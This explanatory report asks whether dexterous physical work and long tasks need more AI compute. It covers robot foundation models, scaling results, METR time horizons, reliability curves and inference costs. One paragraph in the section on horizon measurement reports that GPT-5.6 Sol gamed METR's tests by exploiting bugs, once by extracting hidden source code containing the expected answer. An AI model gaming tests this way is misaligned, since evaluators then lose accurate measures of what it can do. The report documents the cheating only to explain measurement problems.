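A robot foundation model is a large model that learns from many kinds of physical activity before developers adapt it to particular robots and tasks. Most such models take in camera images, a written instruction and the positions of the robot's joints, and produce a short series of movements. Developers usually begin with a model that has already learned from text and images on the web, so it can recognise a mug and understand an instruction to move it. They then pretrain it on demonstrations, which are recordings of people or robots handling things. The model predicts the next movement, and training adjusts it to reduce the error:

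error = average of (predicted movement − demonstrated movement)²

In the last stage, developers adapt the model to one robot and one task using more demonstrations, from a single demonstration to hundreds of hours of them.

Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) followed these stages at NVIDIA in *EgoScale*. They pretrained a model on 20,854 hours of video, mostly from head-mounted cameras that people wore in homes, shops and workshops. They then trained it briefly on 344 tabletop tasks that both people and a robot performed, using only about 50 hours of human recordings and 4 hours of robot recordings. Finally, the model learned each test task from up to 100 demonstrations in which a person controlled the robot.

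Developers cannot download this kind of data as they can text. A cooking video shows a knife moving, but it doesn't record the angle of each finger joint or how hard the cook is pressing. *EgoDex* (2025) describes teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through a task, as the leading way to collect demonstrations. *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (Sartor and Thompson, 2024) points out that such data grows only with the hours people put in, and that one robot can't supply more than 24 hours of it a day. Robots also differ in shape, so a recording made with a two-fingered gripper is of limited use to a five-fingered hand. Simulators can generate practice data from compute alone, but skills that work in a simulator often fail on real objects.

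Many developers now record people instead, using wearable cameras and sensors. Zheng and colleagues used software to estimate finger positions in their videos, then converted these into joint angles for a robot hand. When they used only the wrist movement, the robot did badly, especially at using tongs and separating playing cards. The detail that ordinary video leaves out is therefore important for dexterity.

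### Robots use about 1 percent of frontier compute

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest models for manipulation, or handling objects, typically used about 1 percent as much training compute as frontier models in other fields. It collected 26 models tested on real robots, fitted a trend to the 14 that had ranked among the five largest of their time, and compared that trend with the one for the largest AI models of all kinds.

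Even the 1 percent figure overstates how much training went into movement, because Epoch AI counted all the compute behind any part of a model that affects the robot's actions, including earlier training on text and images. The largest robot-specific training effort it found, for NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5, took about 10²³ FLOP. Grok 4, the largest model in the comparison, took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 5,000 times as much.

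Epoch AI concludes that a lack of compute is not holding robots back. Many of the best manipulation systems come from labs that also build much larger models, so those labs could have used more compute if it had helped. Epoch AI suspects that the constraint is a shortage of data, and perhaps also the limits of robot hardware.

That is a good argument about 2025, but it doesn't show that dexterity needs little compute. If robot developers had a thousand times more data, they would also need more compute to learn from it. Epoch AI argues that they would already have access to that compute, so progress could be fast once they had the data. Epoch AI also left many models out of its estimates, including Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training compute it could not estimate even to within one and a half orders of magnitude.

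The 1 percent figure is already out of date by Epoch AI's way of counting. In September 2026, researchers began letting the general model GPT-6 Astra choose a robot's movements directly, so all of Astra's training compute now counts towards a robot's actions. If compute had been the main shortage, Astra should have been dexterous.

### What more data and larger models achieve

Sartor and Thompson searched 327 papers for experiments that varied the amount of data, the size of the model or the compute. For each experiment, they fitted a curve of this form:

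error rate = (constant ÷ resource)^α + floor

A larger α means that errors fall faster. The median values imply very different costs for halving the part of the error above the floor:

| Resource | Median α | Increase needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 0.217 | 24 times |
| Model size | 0.172 | 56 times |
| Compute | 0.105 | 736 times |

Compute looks like the least effective of the three, but only one of the 327 papers had varied it, and its largest runs used about 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly one ten-thousandth of what GR00T N1.5 used. The data results are more reliable, and they show that robots need far more data to improve at unfamiliar tasks. At the mean values of α, halving the error took about six times as much data on tasks like those in training but nearly 90 times as much on new ones.

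Later experiments separate the effects of data and compute more cleanly. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) varied the amount of human video from none to 7,831 hours while keeping the model, the robot data and the number of training steps the same. Success on four real-robot tasks rose with every increase, which extra compute cannot explain. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) found that when a model was trained on a quarter or less of a 20,000-hour dataset, longer training eventually increased its errors on new examples, a sign that it was memorising. With the full dataset, larger models made smaller errors, so more compute helped once there was enough data.

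Zheng and colleagues pretrained models on between 1,000 and 20,000 hours of human video. The average score on five real-robot tasks, such as moving liquid between tubes with a syringe, rose from 0.30 to 0.71. The score gives credit for partial progress, so 0.71 does not mean that the robot finished 71 percent of its attempts. The error in predicting hand movements fell in a nearly perfect straight line with the logarithm of the amount of data, D:

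error = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

Zheng and colleagues define D in hours, but that would make the error negative above about 3,000 hours. The formula makes sense if D is in thousands of hours. The error would then reach zero at about 3 million hours, so the line has to flatten before that point.

The robotics company Generalist has much more data than NVIDIA used. In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* described training on 270,000 hours of real-world manipulation. Models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving, while models with 6 and 7 billion kept learning from additional data. Generalist calls this a phase transition and suggests that physical skill takes more compute to emerge than abstract reasoning does. But three model sizes are too few to locate a threshold. Even a threshold near 7 billion parameters would not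 be much of an obstacle, since GPT-3 was already 25 times larger in 2020.

GEN-1 followed in April 2026, with over 500,000 hours of data. The pretraining data came from devices that people wore, with no robot data at all, and the model then needed about one hour of robot data for each task. Generalist compared it with GEN-0 and with a model that had no pretraining:

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
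|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum cleaner | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The improvement is large, but it doesn't show which resource was responsible. Between the two models, Generalist added both data and compute, changed the training methods, let the robots learn from their own experience, and used new techniques when running the model. It also chose the tasks, and acknowledges that others it tried did not reach 99 percent.

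GEN-1.5, from August 2026, is more informative about transfer between skills. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports an average success rate of 59 percent on ten tasks after the model had seen one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, with no further training. Ten training steps on five minutes of data per task raised this to 83 percent. Those steps changed the parameters by less than 0.15 percent, so the model seems to have already had most of the necessary skill.

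If this holds for harder work, a single large training run could let robots learn each later skill with very little extra compute, and the tail of physical tasks would take much less compute than one would expect from the number of tasks. But the tasks so far are short, such as opening a zip or twisting the lid off a jar. A plumber has to combine hundreds of such movements, often in a space too cramped to see into.

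### How robots do in outside tests

Companies produced most of these results by testing their own models on tasks they chose, often with only ten or twenty attempts each. Independent reviewers have been less impressed. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a February 2026 review of the evidence on industrial and household robots for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain found that warehouse robots could pick up varied items more than 99 percent of the time, but that most other manipulation had not left the laboratory. They considered the main bottleneck to be transfer to new objects and places, which few demonstrations had tested.

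The RoboDojo benchmark compares robot models on 42 simulated tasks. Xiaomi-Robotics-1, whose developers had over 100,000 hours of data, completed 13.9 percent of attempts. The best specialised model, DM0.5, completed 19.3 percent. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra without training it for robots. It completed 22.5 percent, more than any of the 40 specialised models on the leaderboard. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 completed 0.9 percent.

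The average hides a sharp divide:

| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| New objects and scenes | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Long sequences | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |

Astra was much better than the specialised models at working out what to do, but much worse at doing it precisely. It could arrange numbered blocks to make the largest number, but it never managed to insert tubes into a rack, which DM0.5 did in 59 percent of attempts. Zhang and colleagues gave written task descriptions to Astra but not to the specialised models, so the comparison is not entirely fair. Still, frontier-scale compute evidently improved understanding far more than fine control.

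Tests on real robots show the same divide. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that Astra picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 attempts but failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) found that Astra made useful decisions about a task but had trouble coordinating the fingers of a robot hand.

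General models are nonetheless improving quickly at physical work. In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) had nine of them control a pair of real robot arms on six tasks, such as stacking bowls and putting the cap on a pen. Between July and October 2026, the best score was doubling every 54 days. It reached 48 percent, so it can double only once more. The score again counts partial progress, and models rarely finished a whole task within the limit of 40 actions. GPT-6 Astra graded all the attempts, including its own.

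### A robot has little time to think

A robot holding a slippery glass has to react at once, so it can't think for hours as a model proving theorems can. GEN-1.5 produces 100 movement commands a second. Even the fastest general model that Leet and colleagues tested took more than a minute, on average, to complete one step such as putting an object in a safe, and the API charges for that step came to $4.51.

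Extra thinking time can make up for a lack of skill in a simulator, because nothing moves while the model reasons. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports that Astra's success rate on RoboDojo reached 81.9 percent when it could study demonstrations and take up to ten times the usual number of steps. An attempt took over three hours on average. Real robots could not rely on the same approach, because failed attempts can damage equipment or irreversibly spill liquid.

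Developers get around the delay by having a large, slow model decide what to do and a small, fast one move the arm. Another method is to have the large model plan a series of movements at once. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleVLA*, did this with a general model of 552 billion parameters, which needed 216 milliseconds for each series, compared with 115 for a model with 2 billion parameters. The larger model still finished sooner because it handled a real plug better.

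But the larger model needed four data-centre chips, while the smaller one used only one. Few mobile robots could carry and power four, so the model would have to run elsewhere, over a dependable connection. For quick physical work, developers mostly can't make up for a smaller training run by giving the model more time to compute each action, so more of the skill has to come from training. That could widen the gap in training compute, though less for work that allows pauses, such as much of plumbing.

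### Three views of what is missing

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in 2025 that robots face a "100,000-year data gap", roughly the time a person would need to read all the text used to train a large language model. GEN-1's 500,000 hours amount to 57 years. Generalist said in late 2025 that it was collecting 10,000 hours a week. At that rate, collecting 100,000 years of recordings would take about 1,700 years, or about 11 years if the rate doubled every year.

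Generalist nevertheless said in the same article that robotics was "no longer limited by data". A year later, *RoboJEPA* (2026) still called good interaction data scarce. Both statements may be true, since few other developers have a dataset like Generalist's.

An hour of reading and an hour of handling objects are also hard to compare. Someone awake 16 hours a day would take about 86 years to reach 500,000 waking hours, and people become dexterous long before that. GEN-1 has had more hours of practice to learn from than any person, yet it has mastered only simple tasks. Either its algorithms learn less from each hour, or people inherit much of the skill, or the recordings leave out something important.

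Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the robot maker iRobot, argued in 2025 that robots lack the sense of touch they need for dexterity. People constantly adjust their grip to what their fingers feel, and video doesn't record those sensations. In Leet and colleagues' test, the bowls had such thin walls that the gripper gave the same reading whether it had caught a bowl or closed on air, so a model could check only by trying to lift it. A hand with a sense of touch would have detected the bowl immediately. Rivière and Denain also quote a robotics expert who called using a key extremely hard "without any force sensing".

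However, robots have learned some delicate tasks without a sense of touch. In one of Yu and colleagues' tests, a robot with two arms and three cameras plugged a phone charger into a power strip in 9 of 10 attempts when it used the largest model. Cameras may work in place of touch where the robot can see the point of contact, but they may work poorly where the view is blocked, such as behind a sink.

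Optimists expect robots to need much less data of their own because general models and human video will supply most of what they have to learn. Yu and colleagues give the best evidence for this. They kept the robot demonstrations and the part of the system that produces movements the same, and changed only the general model that interprets images and instructions. On one set of simulated tasks, compute used for general training replaced four-fifths of the robot data. The 552-billion-parameter model reached 87.8 percent with 10 demonstrations per task, slightly better than the 85.6 percent that a 2-billion-parameter model reached with 50.

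Model size alone does not explain this. In simulated kitchens, models with 2 billion and 32 billion parameters did about equally well, and only the largest model, from a different developer, was clearly better. Training on robot data also helped nearly as much as using a larger model. In the charger test, a small model succeeded in 4 of 10 attempts, while another small model that had trained on a lot of robot data succeeded in 8. Astra, which had vast general training but no demonstrations, inserted no plugs in its own test. General training seems to reduce the number of demonstrations a robot needs without eliminating the need for them.

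General models may also be able to produce the demonstrations. *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026) describes a system in which a frontier model operates a robot slowly, learns from its mistakes and records new training examples for a faster model. Developers could then use compute to generate data. This works best for tasks the frontier model can already do, and those tasks so far exclude much of the precise work where data is most needed.

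### What physical work adds to the compute gap

If Goldberg is right, the compute gap poorly predicts when robots will take over physical work, because the pace depends on how quickly people can record that work. If Brooks is right, developers need better sensors and new recordings made with them, and more compute or video won't be enough without them. In either case, physical work could delay full automation by years without widening the compute gap. But if general models can supply most of the skill, robots will benefit from the same large training runs as office software, and physical and cognitive work may be automated closer together than the history of robotics suggests.

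Physical work widens the gap only if it needs a larger training run than the hardest cognitive task, which Davidson put at 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The largest robot-specific effort in Epoch AI's data used 10²³ FLOP. If algorithms improved sixfold a year from 2020 to 2025, as Ho and colleagues estimate for language models, the same effort would have needed nearly 10²⁷ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Robot training could then grow about a billionfold before it widened the gap.

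Whether that is enough depends on how fast errors fall with compute. At Sartor and Thompson's median rate, nine orders of magnitude more compute would reduce errors only about ninefold, slightly less than the tenfold reduction needed to go from 99% to 99.9% reliability. At the much faster rate they found for pretraining, it would reduce errors more than 500-fold. Both rates come from the same small experiment, and neither accounts for the new data that developers would surely collect. Dexterity could still need more compute than any cognitive task, but more demonstrations and a sense of touch would probably fix the failures of 2026's robots before more compute would.

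## Long tasks and the reliability they demand

Long tasks could widen the compute gap because a model learns less from the same amount of training if it has to wait longer for feedback, and because a longer task gives it more chances to make a mistake that ruins the result. A robot can twist the lid off a jar in seconds, and anyone watching can tell whether it worked, but a clinical trial takes years, and its organisers may not discover an early mistake until the trial is over.

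### Late feedback

Ajeya Cotra set out the argument about feedback in a 2020 report that used biological comparisons, such as the brain's computing power, to estimate the compute needed to train transformative AI. The key quantity is the "effective horizon length". The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, quotes Cotra's definition: how much data a model must process, on average, to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. Cotra measured this in subjective seconds, or seconds of the model's own experience. Total compute is then roughly a product:

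training compute = compute per second × horizon length in seconds × number of examples

A model that predicts the next word of a text learns immediately whether it was right, so its horizon is about a second. Suppose a model could learn to manage a company only by running one for a working year of 2,000 hours and then seeing the profits. Its horizon would be 7.2 million seconds, and training it on the same number of examples would take about 7 million times as much compute. In one scenario in Cotra's report, according to Epoch AI's summary, a single data point spans several years.

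Training takes much less compute if most of it can use short examples. Language models first learn from ordinary text and later practise longer tasks. If a model learns from a billion one-second examples and then a million one-hour examples, its average horizon is about 4.6 seconds. Training then takes about 4.6 times as much compute as the short examples alone, rather than the 3,600 times it would take if every example lasted an hour. This works only if skills learned from text transfer to long projects well enough that a million long examples are enough.

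The wait for feedback can also be much shorter or longer than the task. A programmer on a year-long project can run tests every few minutes. Choosing whom to hire may take an afternoon, but the employer might not know for a year whether the choice was good. Cotra's argument therefore applies best to work that people cannot check along the way, which includes some quick decisions and leaves out many long projects.

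### Accumulating errors

If an agent gets each step right 95 percent of the time and has to complete twenty steps in a row, it succeeds only 36 percent of the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of this effect. The agent has the same chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task, whether that minute comes early or late. Statisticians call this a constant hazard rate. It implies that success falls by half with every additional stretch of length h:

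success = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, and h is the 50 percent time horizon, the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time. It works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Solving for t gives the longest task that the agent can do at any required success rate p:

t = h × log₂(1/p)

| Required success rate | Longest task | If h is 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
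| 50 percent | h | 12 hours |
| 80 percent | 0.32h | 3.9 hours |
| 90 percent | 0.15h | 1.8 hours |
| 99 percent | h/69 | 10 minutes |
| 99.9 percent | h/693 | 1 minute |

An agent with a 1 percent chance of failing in each minute has a time horizon of 69 minutes. Cutting the risk to 0.1 percent, which is one more nine of reliability, raises the horizon to 11.5 hours.

An agent could achieve the same improvement by noticing and fixing nine-tenths of its mistakes. The constant-hazard model counts only failures that end the attempt, and many errors are reversible. A programmer who breaks something can restore yesterday's version, but a surgeon often can't undo a mistake. Long tasks therefore require great reliability mainly when mistakes are hard to detect or undo.

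### How METR measures time horizons

The best measurements of how well AI handles longer tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains its method. METR pays skilled professionals, who average about five years of relevant experience, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeed. When it has no reliable times, METR uses expert estimates or times from quality checks.

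AI agents then attempt each task several times, and a computer usually scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve to the results for each model:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

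Time horizons have grown exponentially. METR expanded its test from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026 and found that the 50 percent horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024 (METR, 2026). GPT-4 managed tasks of about 3.5 minutes in March 2023. Less than three years later, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks of about 12 hours, some 200 times longer.

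In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the best horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, after seeing the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra called that forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

### Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty

The result for Opus 4.6 also tests the constant-hazard model. METR first put Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon at about 14.5 hours, then fixed a statistical mistake and lowered it to 11 hours 59 minutes. The constant-hazard model predicts an 80 percent horizon of 4.7 hours from the original figure, or 3.9 hours from the corrected one. The actual 80 percent horizon is about 1 hour 10 minutes, so Opus 4.6 fails at fairly short tasks much more often than it would if its risk of failure depended only on length.

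Hamilton (2026) tried a more flexible model, the Weibull distribution, in which the hazard can rise or fall as a task goes on:

success = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k equals 1, this is Ord's original model. A k below 1 means the hazard falls over time. Hamilton found k below 1 for every AI model tested, usually around 0.6. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted this as good evidence against the constant-hazard hypothesis.

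The hazard can fall even if agents do not become more careful as they work, because some tasks are riskier than others of the same length. Attempts at the riskier tasks mostly fail early, so the attempts still going are mostly at the safer ones. METR's results fit this explanation. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If length were all that mattered, its success rate would have been close to half on nearly every task.

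The choice of model makes an enormous difference at high reliability. With Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours, the three curves give:

| Curve | 80 percent horizon | 99 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3 hours 51 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Weibull with k = 0.6 | 1 hour 49 minutes | 37 seconds |
| METR's curve, fitted to the 50 and 80 percent horizons | 1 hour 10 minutes | 19 seconds |

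The figures in the last column are extrapolations. Ord gives an example in which the Weibull curve and METR's kind of curve differ twentyfold at 99 percent, and notes that the data are not enough to tell which is right. METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks.

A falling hazard raises the chance of success on very long tasks. On a task ten times longer than its 50 percent horizon, an agent would succeed only 0.1 percent of the time with a constant hazard, but about 6 percent of the time with k at 0.6. For people, k is about 0.37, which implies a success rate of around 20 percent at ten times their own horizon. An AI with the same 50 percent horizon as a person would therefore be worse at the longest projects.

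According to Ord, newer models have improved by lowering the hazard throughout the task, while k has hardly changed. Short and long tasks have therefore become easier together, as the argument from general capability predicts. But an agent with the same k as its predecessors must still improve a lot to go from succeeding half the time to succeeding almost always.

### Why readings above 16 hours are unreliable

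METR warns that it cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with the January 2026 task set. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 17 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Even for Opus 4.6, the interval was 5 to 61 hours.

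The lengths of the longest tasks are also uncertain. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, METR timed people on only five and estimated the rest. METR (2026) analyzed its methods and found that about 80 percent of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are probably too long, which inflates the horizons of the best models. One attempt to correct for this cut Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes.

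With so little information about long tasks, results on easy ones can distort the estimate of a model's time horizon. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve became steeper. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cut the estimate to just over 7 hours.

Cheating has made time horizons harder to measure. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the tests, in one case by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated a horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted such attempts as failures, 71 hours when it excluded them, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. It considers none of these figures robust.

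The growth rate of models' time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, although a consistent error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR overestimated the length of every task by a factor of two, every model's horizon would be double its true value, but the doubling time would not change. An error that affected long tasks more than short ones would distort the growth rate too. ErnestScribbler could not test for one possible cause of such an error, that more skilled people may have attempted the harder tasks.

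In November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding.

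### Whether long tasks need vastly more training compute

The growth of time horizons gives a rough idea of how much compute longer tasks require. Korinek estimated that the effective compute used to train leading models was growing tenfold a year. If that growth produced all of the increase in horizons, then:

orders of magnitude of compute for tasks ten times longer = 1 ÷ (orders of magnitude the horizon grows per year)

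| METR's trend | Growth in horizon per year | Compute for tasks ten times longer | Compute to go from 12 hours to a working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 3.6 times | 60 times | 9,000 times |
| Since 2023 | 6.9 times | 16 times | 450 times |
| Since 2024 | 17 times | 6 times | 60 times |

On the longest trend, moving from 12-hour tasks to year-long ones would take almost as much extra compute as Davidson's whole gap, and on the most recent trend, less than a 100-fold increase. Both are far less than the million-fold increase that the quantization model of rare cases, with α at 0.4, would require for each extra nine of reliability. Agents have therefore evidently become reliable with less compute than learning rare skills one at a time would take.

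The recent rate may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post, reports that compute and time horizons had both grown three- to fourfold a year, but horizons then sped up to about tenfold a year without faster growth in compute. It attributes this to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Developers could expand this practice quickly while it used only a small part of their compute. The post predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once practice uses a large part. If so, the row for the whole period since 2019 may be the better guide to the longest tasks.

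Part of the acceleration could also be an illusion. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed results for 26 AI models and found that tasks which take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models made much of this easier gain in 2024, going from 6 minutes for GPT-4o in May to 38 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December.

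But progress stayed fast beyond the easy stretch. From o1 to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about every 100 days. The evidence on tasks of up to about 12 hours does not support the claim that each increase in length takes vastly more training compute than the last. We can infer little from it about projects that take months, because nobody has tested AI on enough of them.

Making agents more reliable could take more compute than extending the length of tasks they can do. At the rate horizons have grown with compute since 2023, an agent that succeeds half the time at tasks of a given length would need about 150 times as much compute to succeed 99 percent of the time if its hazard were constant, and about 4,500 times as much if k were 0.6. This is one way a long tail of hard tasks could remain even though horizons are growing quickly.

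Full automation may not require such reliability, however, since people often fail at long projects too. Many long jobs also consist of short tasks. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks, since a thousand people could each do one. Most of a bookkeeper's year is work of this kind, but a scientist's may not be, because each experiment depends on the results of the last.

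### Clean tests and real projects

The main objection to using time horizons as evidence about the economy is that METR's tasks are much cleaner than most jobs. They come with complete instructions and clear criteria for success, and require no cooperation with other people. Their difficulty is also calibrated to someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, whereas an experienced employee already knows the code, the customers and what the team tried last year. An AI with an eight-hour horizon therefore may not be able to do eight hours of an employee's work.

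METR's own research supports this objection. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Horizons in other subjects have grown at similar rates but from different starting points, and METR expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all paid work. If the horizon for some occupation is a thousand times shorter than for software, it will take ten doublings to reach software's current level, or about three and a half years at the rate since 2023.

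The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is a test closer to real work. It gives AI agents projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

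The odds of success thus rose about 27-fold in 13 months. In the simple model of general capability, where ten times as much compute multiplies the odds of success by ten, this would take 27 times as much effective compute, or 1.4 orders of magnitude. That is close to the 1.5 orders of magnitude a year implied by the Epoch Capabilities Index. Performance on real projects has therefore improved about as fast as ordinary benchmarks would suggest, with no sign so far of a separate barrier that only vastly more compute could overcome.

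The same model implies that going from 41.3 to 99 percent would take about 140 times more compute. This estimate is probably too low if the remaining projects are harder than those AI can already do. Part of the improvement may also have come from letting the models work for longer, which raises the cost of each task rather than the cost of training.

Freelance projects are still easier to specify and assess than most jobs. The client writes down what they want and receives a finished product, such as a drawing or a video, that someone can compare with a professional's. An employee often has to work out what the organisation needs, persuade colleagues to help, and deal with the consequences of decisions made months before. Longer tests would measure some of this, but an AI could master year-long projects with clear goals and still do badly at work where nobody has written the goals down.

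## The compute spent running AI on the hardest tasks

A model may complete a longer project if it can work for longer, but the extra computing adds to the cost of every such project. Davidson's compute gap counts only training compute, so it could close while AI still costs more than a person on the hardest tasks.

The cost of one completed task has two parts:

cost per task = (training cost ÷ number of tasks the model ever completes) + inference cost

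Suppose a training run costs $1 billion and the model goes on to complete a billion tasks. Training then adds $1 to the cost of each task. If checking a company's accounts takes $600 of inference and an accountant charges $500, the ratio of AI cost to human cost is about 1.2. The AI can do the work, but no firm would save money by using it, even if the training cost were spread over many more tasks.

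Davidson's framework partly accounts for the cost of running AI on hard tasks, because it counts AI as able to "readily" do a task only if using it would be profitable. But we can't tell from a figure for training compute which tasks would be too expensive to run AI on.

### Paying for failed attempts

Inference costs more when a model needs several attempts. METR (2026), in a review of ways to measure AI ability, describes a formula from Erol and colleagues for the average cost of one correct result:

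cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

If an attempt costs $30 and one in five succeeds, each success costs $150. This assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, so it doesn't apply to tasks that a model always fails.

Retries take much less compute if the model can find its mistakes early. An agent that checks each step of a task has to redo only the step that failed, whereas one that detects an error only at the end has to redo the whole task.

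| Steps in the task | Average steps paid for if errors appear only at the end | Average steps paid for if errors appear at once |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29 | 11 |
| 20 | 165 | 22 |
| 50 | 9,700 | 56 |

Using AI for hard tasks also requires checking which attempts succeeded. A computer can test a program almost for free, but an expert might charge $200 to check an engineering design. If each attempt costs $30 in inference and one in five succeeds, a usable design takes five attempts on average and costs $1,150, made up of $150 for inference and $1,000 for checking. An engineer who would do the job for $1,000 is cheaper.

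Failed attempts also tend to use more compute than successful ones. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) tested 27 models on 191 tasks and found that failed runs typically took about twice as many rounds of text generation. Token use rose faster than the number of rounds, so a failed run may use roughly three times as much compute as a successful one.

### Whether longer tasks cost more per hour

If AI became more expensive relative to people as tasks grew longer, growth in time horizons would overstate how soon firms could use AI for long projects. In December 2025, Ord argued in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that this was probably happening. Ord's evidence was a METR chart showing how agents' 50 percent time horizons increased with the amount they could spend on each task. Ord divided the spending by the horizon to get an hourly cost. An agent that needs $20 to reach a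 two-hour horizon costs $10 for each hour the task would take a person.

An agent's hourly cost falls at first as its budget grows, then rises as extra spending achieves less. At their cheapest points, the agents cost from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 an hour for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 an hour for a human software engineer. They cost far more near the limits of their ability. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour by the time its horizon had almost stopped growing, GPT-5 about $120 an hour for two-hour tasks, and o3 $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half.

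Agents with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and expected practical use to fall further behind METR's trend. But he warned that the true costs of OpenAI's reasoning models might be several times lower than METR's estimates, which were based on the prices of o1, an especially expensive model.

In 2026, a critic of this analysis used METR's public data to reach the opposite conclusion. For each successful attempt at a task close to a model's 50 percent horizon, the critic divided the inference cost by the cost of having a person do the task. The ratio was typically about 3 percent for the best recent models, and it showed no upward trend as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

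The methods disagree because Ord's figure depends on the maximum an agent may spend on any one task, while the critic's depends on what it actually spent. METR fits its curve to tasks of every length, so expensive successes on very long tasks can raise a model's horizon, even though that horizon is much shorter than those tasks. In effect, Ord's method may divide the cost of completing a four-hour task by a horizon of 1.6 hours.

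GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours typically cost $1.29, but its fitted horizon reached that range only with a limit of more than $10 per task. Across the models the critic examined, the budget method gave hourly costs 9 to 64 times higher than the typical cost of successful work. Prices must also explain some of the disagreement, because Ord's $120 an hour for GPT-5 implies a budget of $240 for a two-hour task, far above the critic's figure.

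The critic's method includes only successful attempts, and models may succeed mainly at tasks that happen to take little compute. The critic found that cost ratios fell as tasks got longer, but acknowledged that this probably reflects such selection. The finding therefore doesn't show that the long tasks AI still fails at would be equally cheap.

Counting failures raises the cost of AI but doesn't make it more expensive than people. At a 50 percent success rate, each success comes with one failure on average. If the success costs 3 percent of a person's pay and the failure costs three times as much, together they cost about 12 percent of that pay. When the critic included failed attempts in METR's data, cost ratios rose noticeably for o1-preview, o1 and o3, but hardly changed for most other models.

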